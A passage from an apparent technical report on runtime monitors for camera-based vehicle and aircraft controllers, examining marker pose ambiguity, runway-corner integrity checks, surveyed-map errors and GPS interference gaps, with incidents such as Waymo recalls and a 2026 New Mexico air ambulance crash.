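| 20 m | 25 pixels | 0.8 m | 0.35 m |
| 40 m | 12.5 pixels | 3.2 m | 0.70 m |

At 20 metres, an angle error of 4.3 degrees shifts the aircraft's estimated position 1.5 metres to one side, the maximum deviation Boeing allowed.

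### Two orientations that fit the same image

The viewing angle is hardest to measure when the camera is almost directly in front of the marker. An aircraft 20 metres away and 3.5 metres right of the centreline views the marker from 10 degrees to one side. The marker looks 1.5% narrower than it would from straight ahead, which suggests an angle but not which side the aircraft is on. The only clue to the side is that the marker's nearer edge looks about 0.1 pixels taller than its farther edge. If noise hides that difference, a position 3.5 metres left of the centreline fits the image just as well.

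*Mapping and Localization from Planar Markers* (2016) says that the better-fitting solution is always correct when the corners are exact, but can be wrong when they contain noise. It calls choosing between two solutions that fit about equally well unsafe. *Resolving Marker Pose Ambiguity by Robust Rotation Averaging with Clique Constraints* (2019) classes about a quarter of solutions as ambiguous in this way and also warns against taking the midpoint. The midpoint would be especially dangerous for a monitor, because halfway between 3.5 metres left and 3.5 metres right is the centreline.

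The problem can also occur at short range. *A novel encoding element for robust pose estimation using planar fiducials* simulated an ArUco marker 3.3 metres away. The software could not distinguish between tilts from −10 to +10 degrees, and its answer often flipped between two solutions.

A compass or inertial heading accurate to a few degrees will usually show which solution is right. Another remedy is to change the marker's shape. Wakiuchi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *quARtet Marker*, put four small AprilTags on one plate and tilted each by 18 degrees, so that a camera facing the plate views every tag at an angle. When viewed from straight ahead, the average orientation error fell from 2.18 degrees with one flat tag to between 0.24 and 0.47 degrees. At 20 metres, that would reduce the cross-track error from 0.76 metres to 0.16 metres or less. However, they tested a 35-millimetre plate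 made for laboratory robots, so a sign beside a taxiway may perform differently.

The monitor could also keep both solutions and report a conflict only if the camera controller's position disagrees with both. This avoids false alarms when the preferred solution switches from one to the other, but it misses any network error that produces the mirror-image position.

### Missed markers and misplaced corners

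Tests show that markers often go undetected. *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks* (2025) nevertheless argues that marker reading is reliable because it follows explicit rules of logic and geometry, and that missed and false detections normally have no chance of occurring. The explicit rules do make the software easier to verify than a neural network.

Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *BlobBoards*, photographed panels of markers from 1, 2 and 3 metres while turning the panels from edge-on through head-on to edge-on again. The markers were 4 to 12 centimetres wide, and a motion-capture system recorded their true positions. AprilTag 3, the version introduced in *Flexible Layouts for Fiducial Tags*, detected 74% of the markers, and ArUco detected 58%. For the smallest markers, the rates were 69% and 45%. A marker that faces the traffic should be detected more often, because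 these averages include very oblique views.

When AprilTag detected a marker, its median position error was about 3 centimetres for the smallest markers and 2 centimetres for the largest. But 124 readings, roughly one in ten, had an orientation error of more than 10 degrees, which Pritts and colleagues attribute to the two-solution problem. Of these, 94 came from 3 metres away and only 3 from 1 metre. A 4-centimetre marker at 3 metres looks as big to the same camera as a 0.5-metre marker at 37 metres, so a taxiing monitor could easily face similar conditions.

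Covering a small part of a marker's border can prevent detection. When Pritts and colleagues digitally masked 10% of each marker, always across its border, AprilTag's detection rate fell from 74% to 11%. With 20% masked, it detected nothing. Error correction does not help because the software has to find the square before it can read the code.

Some partly covered markers still produced a reading, but those readings were often poor. When 10% of the marker was masked, ArUco's median errors were 19 degrees and 9 centimetres. A valid code identifies the marker but does not confirm that the software has located its corners correctly, so the monitor should not treat a successful reading as proof of an accurate position.

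Pritts and colleagues' new marker handles being covered far better, with 69% still detected when half is hidden. But it relies on a neural network to match small patches of its pattern, so the reference for a monitor that used it would include a learned part.

*Recursive ArUco Markers* (Muñoz-Salinas, Romero-Ramirez and Garrido-Jurado, 2026) tested motion blur in simulation. Standard ArUco markers remained fully detectable until the blur reached 10% of the marker's width, which is 2.5 pixels for the 25-pixel marker above. If the vehicle turns at 10 degrees per second, the image moves about 1.7 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure and 3.5 pixels during a 20-millisecond one. A marker that is easy to read at noon may therefore be too blurred at dusk, when the camera needs a longer exposure.

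A standard marker also becomes undetectable when the camera is so close that the border no longer fits in the image. Muñoz-Salinas and colleagues address this by printing small copies of the marker inside each of its cells. These nested markers were still readable when 65% of the printed area (including its white margin) was outside the image, whereas standard markers failed completely at 25%. The finer pattern tolerates less blur, and was detected every time only when the blur was no more than 6% of the marker's width.

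They also flew a small drone above a 30-centimetre nested marker. Detection was continuous for most of the flight but became unstable above 14 metres. It also failed while the drone was on the pad, because the camera was too close to make out even the inner copies.

### Markers in drone landing

In one drone system, a marker helps to limit what a learned controller can do. Sahu and Kumar (2026), in *RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier*, describe a 1.9-kilogram drone that lands on a larger drone in flight. RTK guides it back to the carrier, and a downward-facing camera then reads a QR code on the landing deck. A small neural network turns position, speed and other data into steering commands. The network does not interpret images, so it is not a camera controller in the sense used so far.

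The drone may descend only while it meets the conditions of a hand-written safety gate. It must be within 0.20 metres of the deck's centre, the latest marker reading must be less than 0.6 seconds old, and the deck must be nearly level. The drone must also move no faster than 0.30 metres per second sideways and 0.35 metres per second vertically. If any condition fails, it stops descending and hovers. The full mission succeeded in 13 of 14 outdoor trials, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 30%.

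Within the 0.6-second age limit, the drone can move 0.18 metres at the permitted sideways speed, which nearly doubles the 0.20-metre allowance. The network also uses the marker reading, so a wrong reading could cause errors in both the network and the gate. RTK stays active throughout and could expose such an error, but the gate does not compare the RTK and marker positions.

*Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (Schroder, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes another drone project, which replaced its conventional marker reader with a neural network because the old reader worked poorly at high altitude, in sun glare and when shadows partly covered the marker. In simulated flights, half of them in bad weather, the share of missed markers fell from 4.00% to 2.67%, and then to 2.00% in a later version.

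Among flights without a collision, poor landings were about as common in the first version, which used the conventional reader (14%), as in the latest version (13%). Across all flights, the rates were 4% and 13%, but the first version's rate was low because most of its flights hit an obstacle before they could land.

Using a network to find markers removes their main benefit for a monitor, because the network can fail in unfamiliar light like any other. This network also doesn't measure the marker's orientation. As a compromise, the network could suggest where the marker is, and conventional software could find the corners and check the code in that part of the image. The network could then still cause the system to miss a marker, but the position would come from the conventional software.

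### One camera for both jobs

If the network and the marker reader use the same camera, comparing their outputs can reveal errors in how the network interprets an image, but it may miss faults in the image itself because many of them affect both.

| Fault | Effect on the marker position | Does the comparison expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network follows a side stripe | None | Yes |
| Unfamiliar shadow on the pavement | None, unless the shadow crosses the marker | Usually |
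| Fog, darkness or sun in the lens | Marker usually unreadable | No, the reference is missing |
| Focal length 5% different from the calibrated value | Distance 5% wrong | Often not, because the network's estimate may shift too |
| Camera knocked out of alignment | Heading wrong, and sometimes position | Often not |
| Frozen image | Position out of date | No, both sources use the old image |

The first row is the strongest argument for markers. TaxiNet mistook a side marking for the centreline even though the image was clear. A marker in the same image would have given a conflicting position.

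In fog or darkness, a marker reader is also less likely than a network to produce a wrong position without warning. The network outputs a position for any image, however poor, but the marker reader needs to find four edges and a valid code. When the image is bad, it usually outputs nothing, so the monitor can at least detect that its reference is missing. Partly covered markers are an exception, as the ArUco errors show.

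A frozen image is harder to detect. If an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, 10 degrees off the line, while the camera keeps sending the same image, it moves 2.6 metres sideways in 3 seconds. The network and the marker reader both still report the same old position. The monitor needs to check that each image is new, for example by comparing the movement between images with the wheel speed.

If the software takes both position and orientation from the marker, turning the camera on its mount changes the vehicle's calculated heading but not the camera's calculated position. However, this method has the two-solution problem. Using a compass or inertial heading avoids that problem, but the calculation then depends on the exact direction in which the camera is mounted. At 20 metres from the marker, a mount that has turned by 1 degree shifts the calculated position by 0.35 metres.

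### What a second camera changes

A second camera with its own lens, mount and electronics protects the monitor from faults in the first. Dirt on one lens, a frozen image or a wrong calibration then affects only one of the two positions, and comparing them can reveal the fault. Fog or a dirty marker can still affect both cameras. C2Land pairs a visible-light camera with an infrared one, which helps with some lighting problems, but an infrared camera can't detect a code that differs from its background only in visible light.

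Pointing the second camera straight down can also make it more useful. Suppose it is mounted under the aircraft, 2 metres above markers 0.2 metres wide on the centreline. With the same focal length of 1,000 pixels, each marker spans 100 pixels, and an angle error of 1 degree shifts the position by only 3.5 centimetres. The sun is also much less likely to shine into the lens.

In this arrangement, a 2,000-pixel-wide image would cover 4 metres of ground, so the markers would leave the view once the camera was about 2 metres from the centreline. The monitor would lose its reference just as the deviation became serious, unless the airport laid rows of markers across the taxiway. At 5 metres per second, the exposure must also stay below 4 milliseconds to keep the blur under 10% of the marker's width.

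### Runway corners found by a network

A runway's surveyed corners can serve the same purpose as markers, but they carry no code to confirm that the software has found the right ones. Recent systems use a neural network to find the corners, then apply RAIM's residual test to the result.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, the network estimates the position of each corner in the image and the likely error in that position. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, then calculates where the surveyed corners should appear in the image. The differences between the calculated and reported positions serve the same purpose as range residuals in RAIM. If they are too large for the estimated errors, the software rejects the whole set of corners.

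Valentin and the other researchers tested the method on 1,261 images of runway approaches. The average corner error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the type of network. The network's error estimates were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. To test the fault detection, they added the error described earlier to every image, placing the far runway end 184 metres too close. The resulting residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones.

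That is a single large fault, and the test images made the network's task easier because the researchers had cropped each one around the runway. The network never had to distinguish the runway from other pavement. If an airport has two parallel runways of the same size and the network picks the wrong one, the four corners it reports still fit the surveyed shape, so the residuals stay small and the aircraft may line up with the wrong runway.

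Errors that affect all the corners alike are also hard to detect. If the network places all four a few pixels too far to the right, the software treats the shift as a slight turn of the camera. The researchers acknowledge that the test gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and cannot detect a fault when the errors are perfectly correlated. Some correlation is likely because one network finds all four corners in one image.

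### How far the corners can bound the error

Passing the residual test does not show how large the remaining error could be, so Bruvik and colleagues added protection levels, which bound that error. In the earlier *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, Li and Waslander (2019) calculated similar bounds for drones that locate themselves by camera, and found them more reliable than the usual bound of three standard deviations.

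Four corners provide eight measurements, because each has a horizontal and a vertical position in the image. The aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns, so only two measurements are left over for checking. If one corner is wrong, the other three still provide the six measurements needed. If two are wrong, only four good measurements remain, and the software can no longer bound the error. In general, the number of faulty points it can allow for is

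maximum number of faulty points = number of points − 3

This limit affects the 184-metre example, because a misplaced far end makes two corners wrong at once. The residual test detected that fault, but a protection level calculated from four corners does not cover two-corner faults in general.

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with random errors of 1 pixel in each measurement. The table gives protection levels along the runway's direction.

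| Distance to runway | Points | Orientation | Along-track protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | From the image | over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | From another instrument | under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | From the image | over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | From the image | about 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | From the image | under 26 m |

Distance along the approach is hard to judge from straight ahead, for the same reason that a marker's range is, but height is much easier. When another instrument supplied the orientation, the vertical level at 2 kilometres was about 6 metres, compared with 2.5 metres sideways.

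Extra points help a lot at first because they add spare measurements for detecting a fault. After that, the protection level is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so halving it takes about four times as many points. The extra points in the simulation lie along the runway's edges, with independent errors. On a real runway, one shadow along an edge could shift many neighbouring points together, and 30 points would then provide much less protection than the table shows.

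### A learned source with an unknown fault rate

The surveyed corners and the geometry are not learned, but the measurements come from a network. The residual test therefore checks whether the network's measurements are consistent with each other and with the runway's shape, but it does not provide a non-learned reference. Conventional line detection, as in C2Land, would replace the network, but the measurements would still depend on the camera.

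The protection levels also depend on Bruvik and colleagues' assumption that corners fail independently, each at an unmeasured rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, two of the four corners would be wrong together about 6 times in 100 million. If the true rate were 1 in 100, this would happen about 6 times in 10,000, which is 60 times the total risk they allowed. Their allowance of 1 in 100,000 is already 50 times looser than the limit for an LPV-200 satellite approach.

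Adding points makes double faults more likely. With 30 points and the assumed fault rate, two or more would be wrong in about 4 images per million, which would use nearly half of the permitted risk. Bruvik and colleagues therefore also calculated protection levels that allow for two faulty points. These levels are larger, but the difference shrinks as points are added.

Measuring the fault rate would take far more data than the existing tests provide. Even if all 5,044 corners in the 1,261 test images had been independent and free of faults, they would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,700. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent corners without a fault. The result would hold only for similar runways, weather and light, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement in conditions such as low sun, snow and worn paint.

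## What does a surveyed map add, and what if it is wrong?

Satellite positions depend on surveys just as markers and runway corners do. The monitor can use a latitude and longitude to trigger a switch only if it also has the runway edge, lane boundary or permitted area in the same coordinate system. A map supplies these, but it can contain errors that the receiver cannot detect.

### From latitude and longitude to metres off the line

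Suppose a runway points 60 degrees clockwise from north and surveyors have measured the position of its threshold. The monitor subtracts the threshold's coordinates from the aircraft's and converts the differences into metres. At 50 degrees latitude, a thousandth of a degree is 111 metres going north but only 72 metres going east. The cross-track error is then

cross-track error = east × cos(runway direction) − north × sin(runway direction)

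A positive result means the aircraft is to the right of the centreline. If the aircraft is 1,000 metres east and 570 metres north of the threshold, the result is 500 − 493.6, or 6.4 metres to the right. The boundary test can compare that figure with the distance to the runway edge.

If the monitor uses the same two conversion factors along an entire 3-kilometre runway, the Earth's curvature shifts the far end of the computed centreline by about 0.9 metres. Converting through three-dimensional coordinates avoids this error. A database that rounds coordinates to four decimal places of a degree can misplace a point by more than 5 metres.

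Taxiways bend, so a map can't describe one with a single direction. The taxiing software by Zhang and colleagues stores a series of points along each centreline, with the curvature and taxiway width at each point. At a junction, the nearest centreline may belong to the wrong taxiway, so the software works out the route from air traffic control's instructions. It returns an error if the instructions fit no route or more than one.

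### Allowing control only in mapped places

A map can also determine where a camera controller is allowed to operate. General Motors uses one this way in Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that steers while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) reports nearly 750,000 equipped vehicles.

According to GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*, Super Cruise locates the vehicle using the map and satellite positioning with real-time corrections, and uses a camera to find the lane markings for steering. Roads are approved in advance, as GM's *On the job* (2025) describes. A contractor scans them with survey-grade lidar, then software removes any road or lane that doesn't meet the requirements, such as one with too many traffic signals close together.

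Super Cruise also depends on a recent map. On the 2018 Cadillac CT6, it checked for updates every six hours, and the driver could not refuse them. After seven months without an update, it stopped working, according to GM TechLink's *Updating the Super Cruise Digital Map Module*. Super Cruise needs a satellite position too. GM's *Super Cruise Unavailable With "No Road Information" Message* (2026), a bulletin for mechanics, describes vehicles that cannot track any satellites, so Super Cruise won't start even on an approved road.

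This restriction does not check whether the camera is right. GM says it allows hands-free driving when the map and the sensors agree, which resembles a comparison test, but the vehicle finds its exact place on the map partly by matching the map to what its sensors detect. A wrong lane detection could therefore shift both the map position and the steering, and the map and sensors might still agree.

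Ford's BlueCruise has a similar restriction. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that hands-free steering works only on approved, precisely mapped highways. On other roads, BlueCruise can still steer, but the driver must hold the wheel. Closed or narrowed lanes usually turn off the hands-free mode, but a work zone alone does not.

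One of the two crashes in the NTSB report happened in a work zone in Philadelphia in March 2024. A Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at 72 mph, where the limit was 45, and two people died. According to the NTSB, the driver failed to respond because of impairment, speeding and disengagement from driving. The crash also shows a limit of approving roads in advance, because conditions on an approved road can change for a night.

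Restricting a controller to certain roads requires much less accurate positioning than measuring its deviation. A position error of 5 metres will rarely place a car on the wrong road on the map, unless a service road runs alongside, but it is more than the width of a lane.

### Adding up the map's errors

To measure deviation, the monitor needs a map about as accurate as its position source. Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *High Definition Map Mapping and Update*, put the usual accuracy of lane-level maps for automated vehicles at 10 to 20 centimetres, but know of no official international document that requires it. For airports, ICAO's data standards specify an accuracy of 1 metre for runway centreline points and half a metre for taxiway centreline points. A 1-metre error would equal two thirds of the deviation that Boeing allowed TaxiNet.

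Surveying the points is only one source of error. Maps usually join the points with straight lines, which cut across the inside of a bend:

largest gap = spacing² ÷ (8 × radius of the bend)

When a map joins its points with straight lines, points 20 metres apart on a bend of 500 metres radius leave a gap of up to 0.1 metres between the line and the curve. On a taxiway turn of 30 metres radius, points 10 metres apart leave a gap of up to about 0.4 metres.

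The map and the receiver may also use different datums, the reference frames that tie coordinates to the Earth. Europe's mapping frame, ETRS89, moves with the continent, while the global frame that GPS uses does not. Europe moves about 2.5 centimetres a year, so the two frames have drifted roughly 0.9 metres apart since 1989. An RTK receiver reports positions in the frame of its base station, so if a car loses RTK and falls back on ordinary GPS, its position can shift by that distance relative to the map, even if both positions are correct in their own frames. For some airports, the datum is unknown. Universal Avionics, which supplies airport data for terrain-warning systems, publishes a list of them.

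The table gives an illustrative error budget for a car on the motorway bend above, using a map that nobody has corrected for plate motion in twelve years.

| Source of error | Size | Included in the receiver's protection level? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of the lane line | 0.05 m | No |
| Straight lines between points | 0.10 m | No |
| Plate motion | 0.30 m | No |
| RTK position with a correct fix | 0.02 m | Yes |

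If all four errors point the same way, they add up to 0.47 metres, most of the 0.57 metres that Reid and colleagues allow on motorways. A better receiver could remove only 0.02 metres of that total. Repeated position measurements don't help either, because the map errors at a given bend are the same each time.

### How a 0.3-metre offset uses up a lane

Suppose the map shows a lane 0.3 metres to the right of where it really is. As worked out earlier, the car has 0.85 metres of free space on each side. Its receiver reports a protection level of 0.40 metres, and the designer allows 0.15 metres for sideways movement while a steering fallback takes over.

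| | Correct map | Map 0.3 m too far right |
|---|---|---|
| Free space on the right | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Protection level | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| Sideways movement | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Map error | 0 m | 0.30 m |
| Deviation the monitor permits | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Deviation that is actually safe | 0.30 m | 0 m |

The protection level is the same in both columns because the receiver calculates it from satellite signals alone. With the wrong map, the monitor would let the car drift until its wheels could be 0.3 metres over the line. On the left, it would switch 0.3 metres too early. In this example, allowing for map error in the boundary test, as drone operators do, would leave no room for deviation.

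The same offset adds error to the comparison test, because the camera measures from the painted line and the reference from the mapped one. With the 0.5-metre threshold used earlier for RTK and ten independent checks a second, a 0.3-metre offset would cause about 800 false alarms an hour.

If the fallback steers by the map, a constant offset can also do more harm than random noise. Zhang and colleagues searched for sensor errors that would put a simulated taxiing aircraft more than 1 metre off the centreline within 3 seconds. One search tool picked errors at random, and the other first tried errors held at their limits, such as a constant bias. For three of the four steering programs, the second tool found failures from all 441 starting conditions, while the random search found them from 19 to 46%. The errors could reach half a metre in position and also affected heading and speed, so these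 rates would not apply to a map offset alone.

### Moved lanes and thresholds

A map can also be correct when surveyors make it and wrong a few months later. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, used data from a fleet of self-driving cars to measure how often this happens on city streets. They divided six US cities into 30-metre squares and looked for permanent changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings over five months. About 7 squares in 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, compared with 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto.

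A 10-kilometre route crosses about 330 such squares. At these rates, the Pittsburgh route would have about two changes in five months, and the Palo Alto route would have roughly a one in five chance of any change. The count excludes highways and temporary changes such as roadworks, which Lambert and Hays describe as far more frequent than permanent ones. *Mind the map!* (2023) notes that some maps may get updates only every few years, to save money. A two-year-old map of the Pittsburgh route would be missing about eleven permanent changes.

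Repainted lanes can cause errors in a system that finds its position from the road surface. The lorries described by Cheng and colleagues compare laser scans with two maps, one of the surroundings' shape and one of how strongly the road surface reflects the laser. When repaving moved the lane markings, the surface map gave a biased position, but the shape map remained accurate. Roadside mowing, which can lower the apparent ground level by a metre, biased the position from the shape map but not the one from the surface map. Using both maps, the system passed all 23 difficult test recordings, while Apollo, an open-source system that relies mainly on the road surface, failed 11.

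Bot Auto also updates its maps daily, which matters because an accurate position does not correct an outdated lane line. If workers have moved the lane by half a metre, the lorry can locate itself to the centimetre while its boundary test still checks that position against the old lane's boundaries.

Airport data takes longer to reach a vehicle. A change has to pass from the national authority to the database supplier and then to each aircraft. IATA's *Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS) Database Validity*, a risk assessment from August 2022, cites a large European airline that typically needs a month to load a new terrain database on all its aircraft of one type, and a smaller airline that aims to do it in a week. The supplier may also learn of a change late or receive too little detail about the new runway layout.

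Honeywell's *Runway Alerts* (2024) lists changes that were missing from a database less than a month old. At Ajaccio in Corsica, the landing threshold at one end of the runway had moved 108 metres inward. A monitor using the old threshold would calculate a 3-degree approach path nearly 6 metres too low, although the cross-track error would be unaffected. At Xianyang airport in China, a runway was due to close for maintenance, and a new one 603 metres to the north was to take its name. With the old database, a monitor that looked up the runway by name would calculate a 603-metre error for an aircraft correctly lined up with the new runway, and would take control from the camera controller even though the controller was right.

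Even a new database release can be incomplete. Garmin's *Displaced Lengths* (2024) warned that its database, effective from 18 April, lacked displaced threshold lengths for more than 80 runways, including one at Geneva and two at Copenhagen. A displaced threshold lies some way along the pavement, and aircraft must land beyond it. The database could therefore show the pavement correctly and still give a monitor the wrong place to land.

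Warning systems that compare a GPS position with stored runways already have this problem. Honeywell expected its system to announce "on taxiway" to crews taking off from a newly extended runway in Montreal. When Fort Lauderdale opened a new runway in September 2014, NBAA (2014), a business aviation association, warned that many aircraft might issue a "too low terrain" alert on approach because their databases did not include it. These notices describe expected alerts and do not record how many occurred. IATA worries that crews who often hear false alerts will start to ignore real ones. An automatic monitor would instead switch to the fallback at every alert, false or not.

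### A missing road edge in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together for such a collision: the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface; the perception system had given the pole a low damage score; the pole was in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

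The map was only part of the cause, but a boundary test using it would not have helped, because the pole was inside the area that the map showed as road. A car heading straight for the pole would have passed the test. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and changed the software and the map, adding hard edges near poles. All the vehicles had the new map within about two weeks of the collision.

A later recall involved roadworks. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways, and in May seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to the driving software, which failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It does not mention a map error. But the Phoenix closures were planned, so an up-to-date map of permitted roads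 could have excluded the closed sections. Waymo's remedy includes operational changes to better identify planned construction zones.

### When the map and the network share a mistake

Suppose engineers train a taxiing network on one runway. They label each image with the aircraft's distance from the mapped centreline, but the map places that line 0.3 metres to the right of the painted one. The network learns to output zero when the aircraft is 0.3 metres right of the paint. In service, the monitor uses the same map and also outputs zero at that position, so the comparison test passes while the aircraft taxis 0.3 metres off the painted line.

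Training in many places reduces this risk if the map errors differ from place to place, because the network cannot learn one consistent offset. Even a datum error partly cancels out if the training data includes both directions of travel, because an offset to the right becomes an offset to the left when the vehicle turns round. The risk is greatest for a network trained on a few runways, always in the same direction.

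A map built by neural networks can cause a similar problem. Wijaya and colleagues describe growing efforts to update maps from ordinary vehicles' cameras, because survey vehicles are too expensive to cover every road often enough. *CleanMAP* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to score how far to trust each image before it is used in an update. For three example images, the model's general confidence scores were 0, 5 and 7.6, compared with a human's 0, 7 and 8. Such screening can remove blurred or obstructed images, but a clear image of a misleading side stripe would probably score well. If the mapping network and the camera controller both mistake that stripe for the lane edge, comparing the controller's output with the map will not reveal the error.

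Software that looks for outdated maps may also depend on accurate maps. Lambert and Hays trained their change detector on recordings with maps they trusted to be accurate, then altered the maps to create examples of mismatches. Any real error in the original maps would train the detector to classify a mismatch as normal.

Tests can hide map errors in the same way. Cheng and colleagues measured their lorries' accuracy against trajectories they had aligned to the laser map. This is a fair test of whether a lorry can find its place on the map, but if the whole map were 0.3 metres out, the lorry's estimated position and the "true" trajectory would be out by the same amount.

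To find such errors, surveyors need to measure some of the painted lines with instruments that were not used to make the map or the training labels. If they check 300 randomly chosen points and find none more than 0.2 metres out, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 points on the map have an error that large. This result holds only until the lines are repainted.

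## What happens when the reference is missing or fails together with the camera?

A monitor can lose its reference even when the map is correct and all the equipment works. Satellite signals do not reach into tunnels, many runways have no ILS, and a marker helps only while a camera can see it. The monitor must then either stop a vehicle that may be steering well or let it continue with a weaker check or no check. The better choice depends on how long the reference is missing and how likely the camera controller is to fail during that time.

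### How long the gaps last

Distance and speed determine how long many gaps last. A car at 30 metres per second spends 33 seconds in each kilometre of tunnel. Driving through Norway's 24.5-kilometre Lærdal tunnel, the longest road tunnel in the world, takes more than 18 minutes at 80 km/h. A bridge 20 metres wide covers a car at motorway speed for less than a second, but would cover a vessel as slow as the one on the Belgian canal for 20 seconds.

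Markers leave short, regular gaps. If they stand 50 metres apart and the camera can read each one from 20 metres away, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second has no readable marker for 6 seconds at a time. Missing one marker extends the gap to 16 seconds.

| Reference | Cause of the gap | Length | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Tunnel | 33 s per km at 30 m/s | Every passage |
| Satellites | Bridge 20 m wide | 0.7 s at 30 m/s, plus the time to regain a fix | Every passage |
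| RTK | Trees and buildings | Intermittent | No fix for 46 to 60% of the time in the Stuttgart park |
| Satellites | Radio interference | Minutes to hours | 57 losses per 1,000 airline flights in 2025 |
| ILS | Aircraft near the antenna | 3 s at Perth, about half a minute at Sydney | Nine suspected cases in 19 weeks on one Sydney runway |
| ILS | None installed | The whole approach | Every approach to that runway |
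| Markers | Out of view | 6 s in the example above | Between every pair of markers |

A map shows tunnels, bridges and runways without an ILS, so a monitor can prepare for those gaps, but interference and disturbed beams usually come without warning. In streets between tall buildings, the receiver often keeps reporting positions that are too inaccurate to use, as in the Austin drive.

### Interference with satellite signals in 2025 and 2026

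Radio interference can drown out satellite signals or replace them with false ones. Either way, the monitor has no usable reference, although with false signals the receiver may still show a position.

Airliners lost GPS 57.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021, according to IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). The 2025 figure is provisional. If no flight lost GPS more than once, about 1 flight in 18 was affected that year. The rates come from data recorded by the aircraft rather than from crew reports.

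That average hides large differences between routes. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article, says that operators flying long-haul from Europe to the Middle East and Asia-Pacific report interference on almost every flight. It also cites an EASA count of about 6,000 incidents with false signals in 2025. A quarter of these occurred during approach, when a landing monitor would need its reference. The summary also quotes an estimate that the true number of incidents is 50 times higher.

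Voluntary reports can exaggerate a trend as well as understate a total. Between 2023 and 2025, reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of false signals by 193%, while the recorded rate of GPS losses rose by 43%, according to IATA figures given in Creamer Media (2026). Some of the growth in reports may therefore reflect more flights, or crews becoming more willing to report.

Latvia's state air navigation company counted 848 cases of GPS interference in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Nozare.lv's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026). The company had counted 26 cases in all of 2022 and 1,276 in all of 2025. A fall in one small country is weak evidence of a wider decline, and EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences*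 (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

Ships have the same problem. ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 affected ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first.

A receiver can remain without a satellite position after the interference ends. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. An airliner cruising at 230 metres per second covers over 400 kilometres in that time, so it could reach an airport free of interference and still have no satellite position for the approach. EASA and EUROCONTROL expect a new standard to require receivers to recover once the aircraft has left the affected area, but the draft was still due for consultation in 2026 or 2027.

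A monitor cannot rely on a warning from the ground either. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all interference with satellite navigation in real time. GAO's later summary, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), describes interference around Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots there used ground-based navigation and radar guidance instead. A camera controller whose monitor accepts only satellite positions would not have had that option.

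### The New Mexico medical flight

On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in the mountains of New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The Department of the Interior wrote in *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation capability. It did not say that the jamming caused the crash, and investigators have not said so either.

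The times below come from NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:52 | The aircraft leaves Roswell for Ruidoso |
| 00:00 | The crew report that they have lost GPS and ask for a heading |
| 00:05 | An air traffic control supervisor contacts the military to stop the jamming |
| 00:07 | The aircraft's position broadcasts return to their normal frequency |
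| 00:08 | The crew report that they can see Ruidoso, and the controller clears them for a visual approach |
| 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military it can resume, and the broadcasts become sparse again |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits a mountain at about 9,950 feet |

The crew had therefore been navigating by sight for several minutes when they crashed. The sky was clear but moonless, and the mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. A GPS tracker on board recorded positions until the end, so the jamming did not affect every receiver equally. In *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told ABC News that losing GPS should not cause the loss of an aircraft and that something else must have contributed. The NTSB does not expect to name a cause until its final report in 2027.

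The record is useful for designing a monitor, although no camera controller was involved. Judging by the position broadcasts, normal GPS service returned for less than three minutes before it deteriorated again. A monitor that resumed relying fully on GPS at the first good position would soon have lost its reference again. The published warning applied for three and a half hours each night, within a radius of about 390 kilometres near the ground, which is far more than any motion sensor can cover without GPS.

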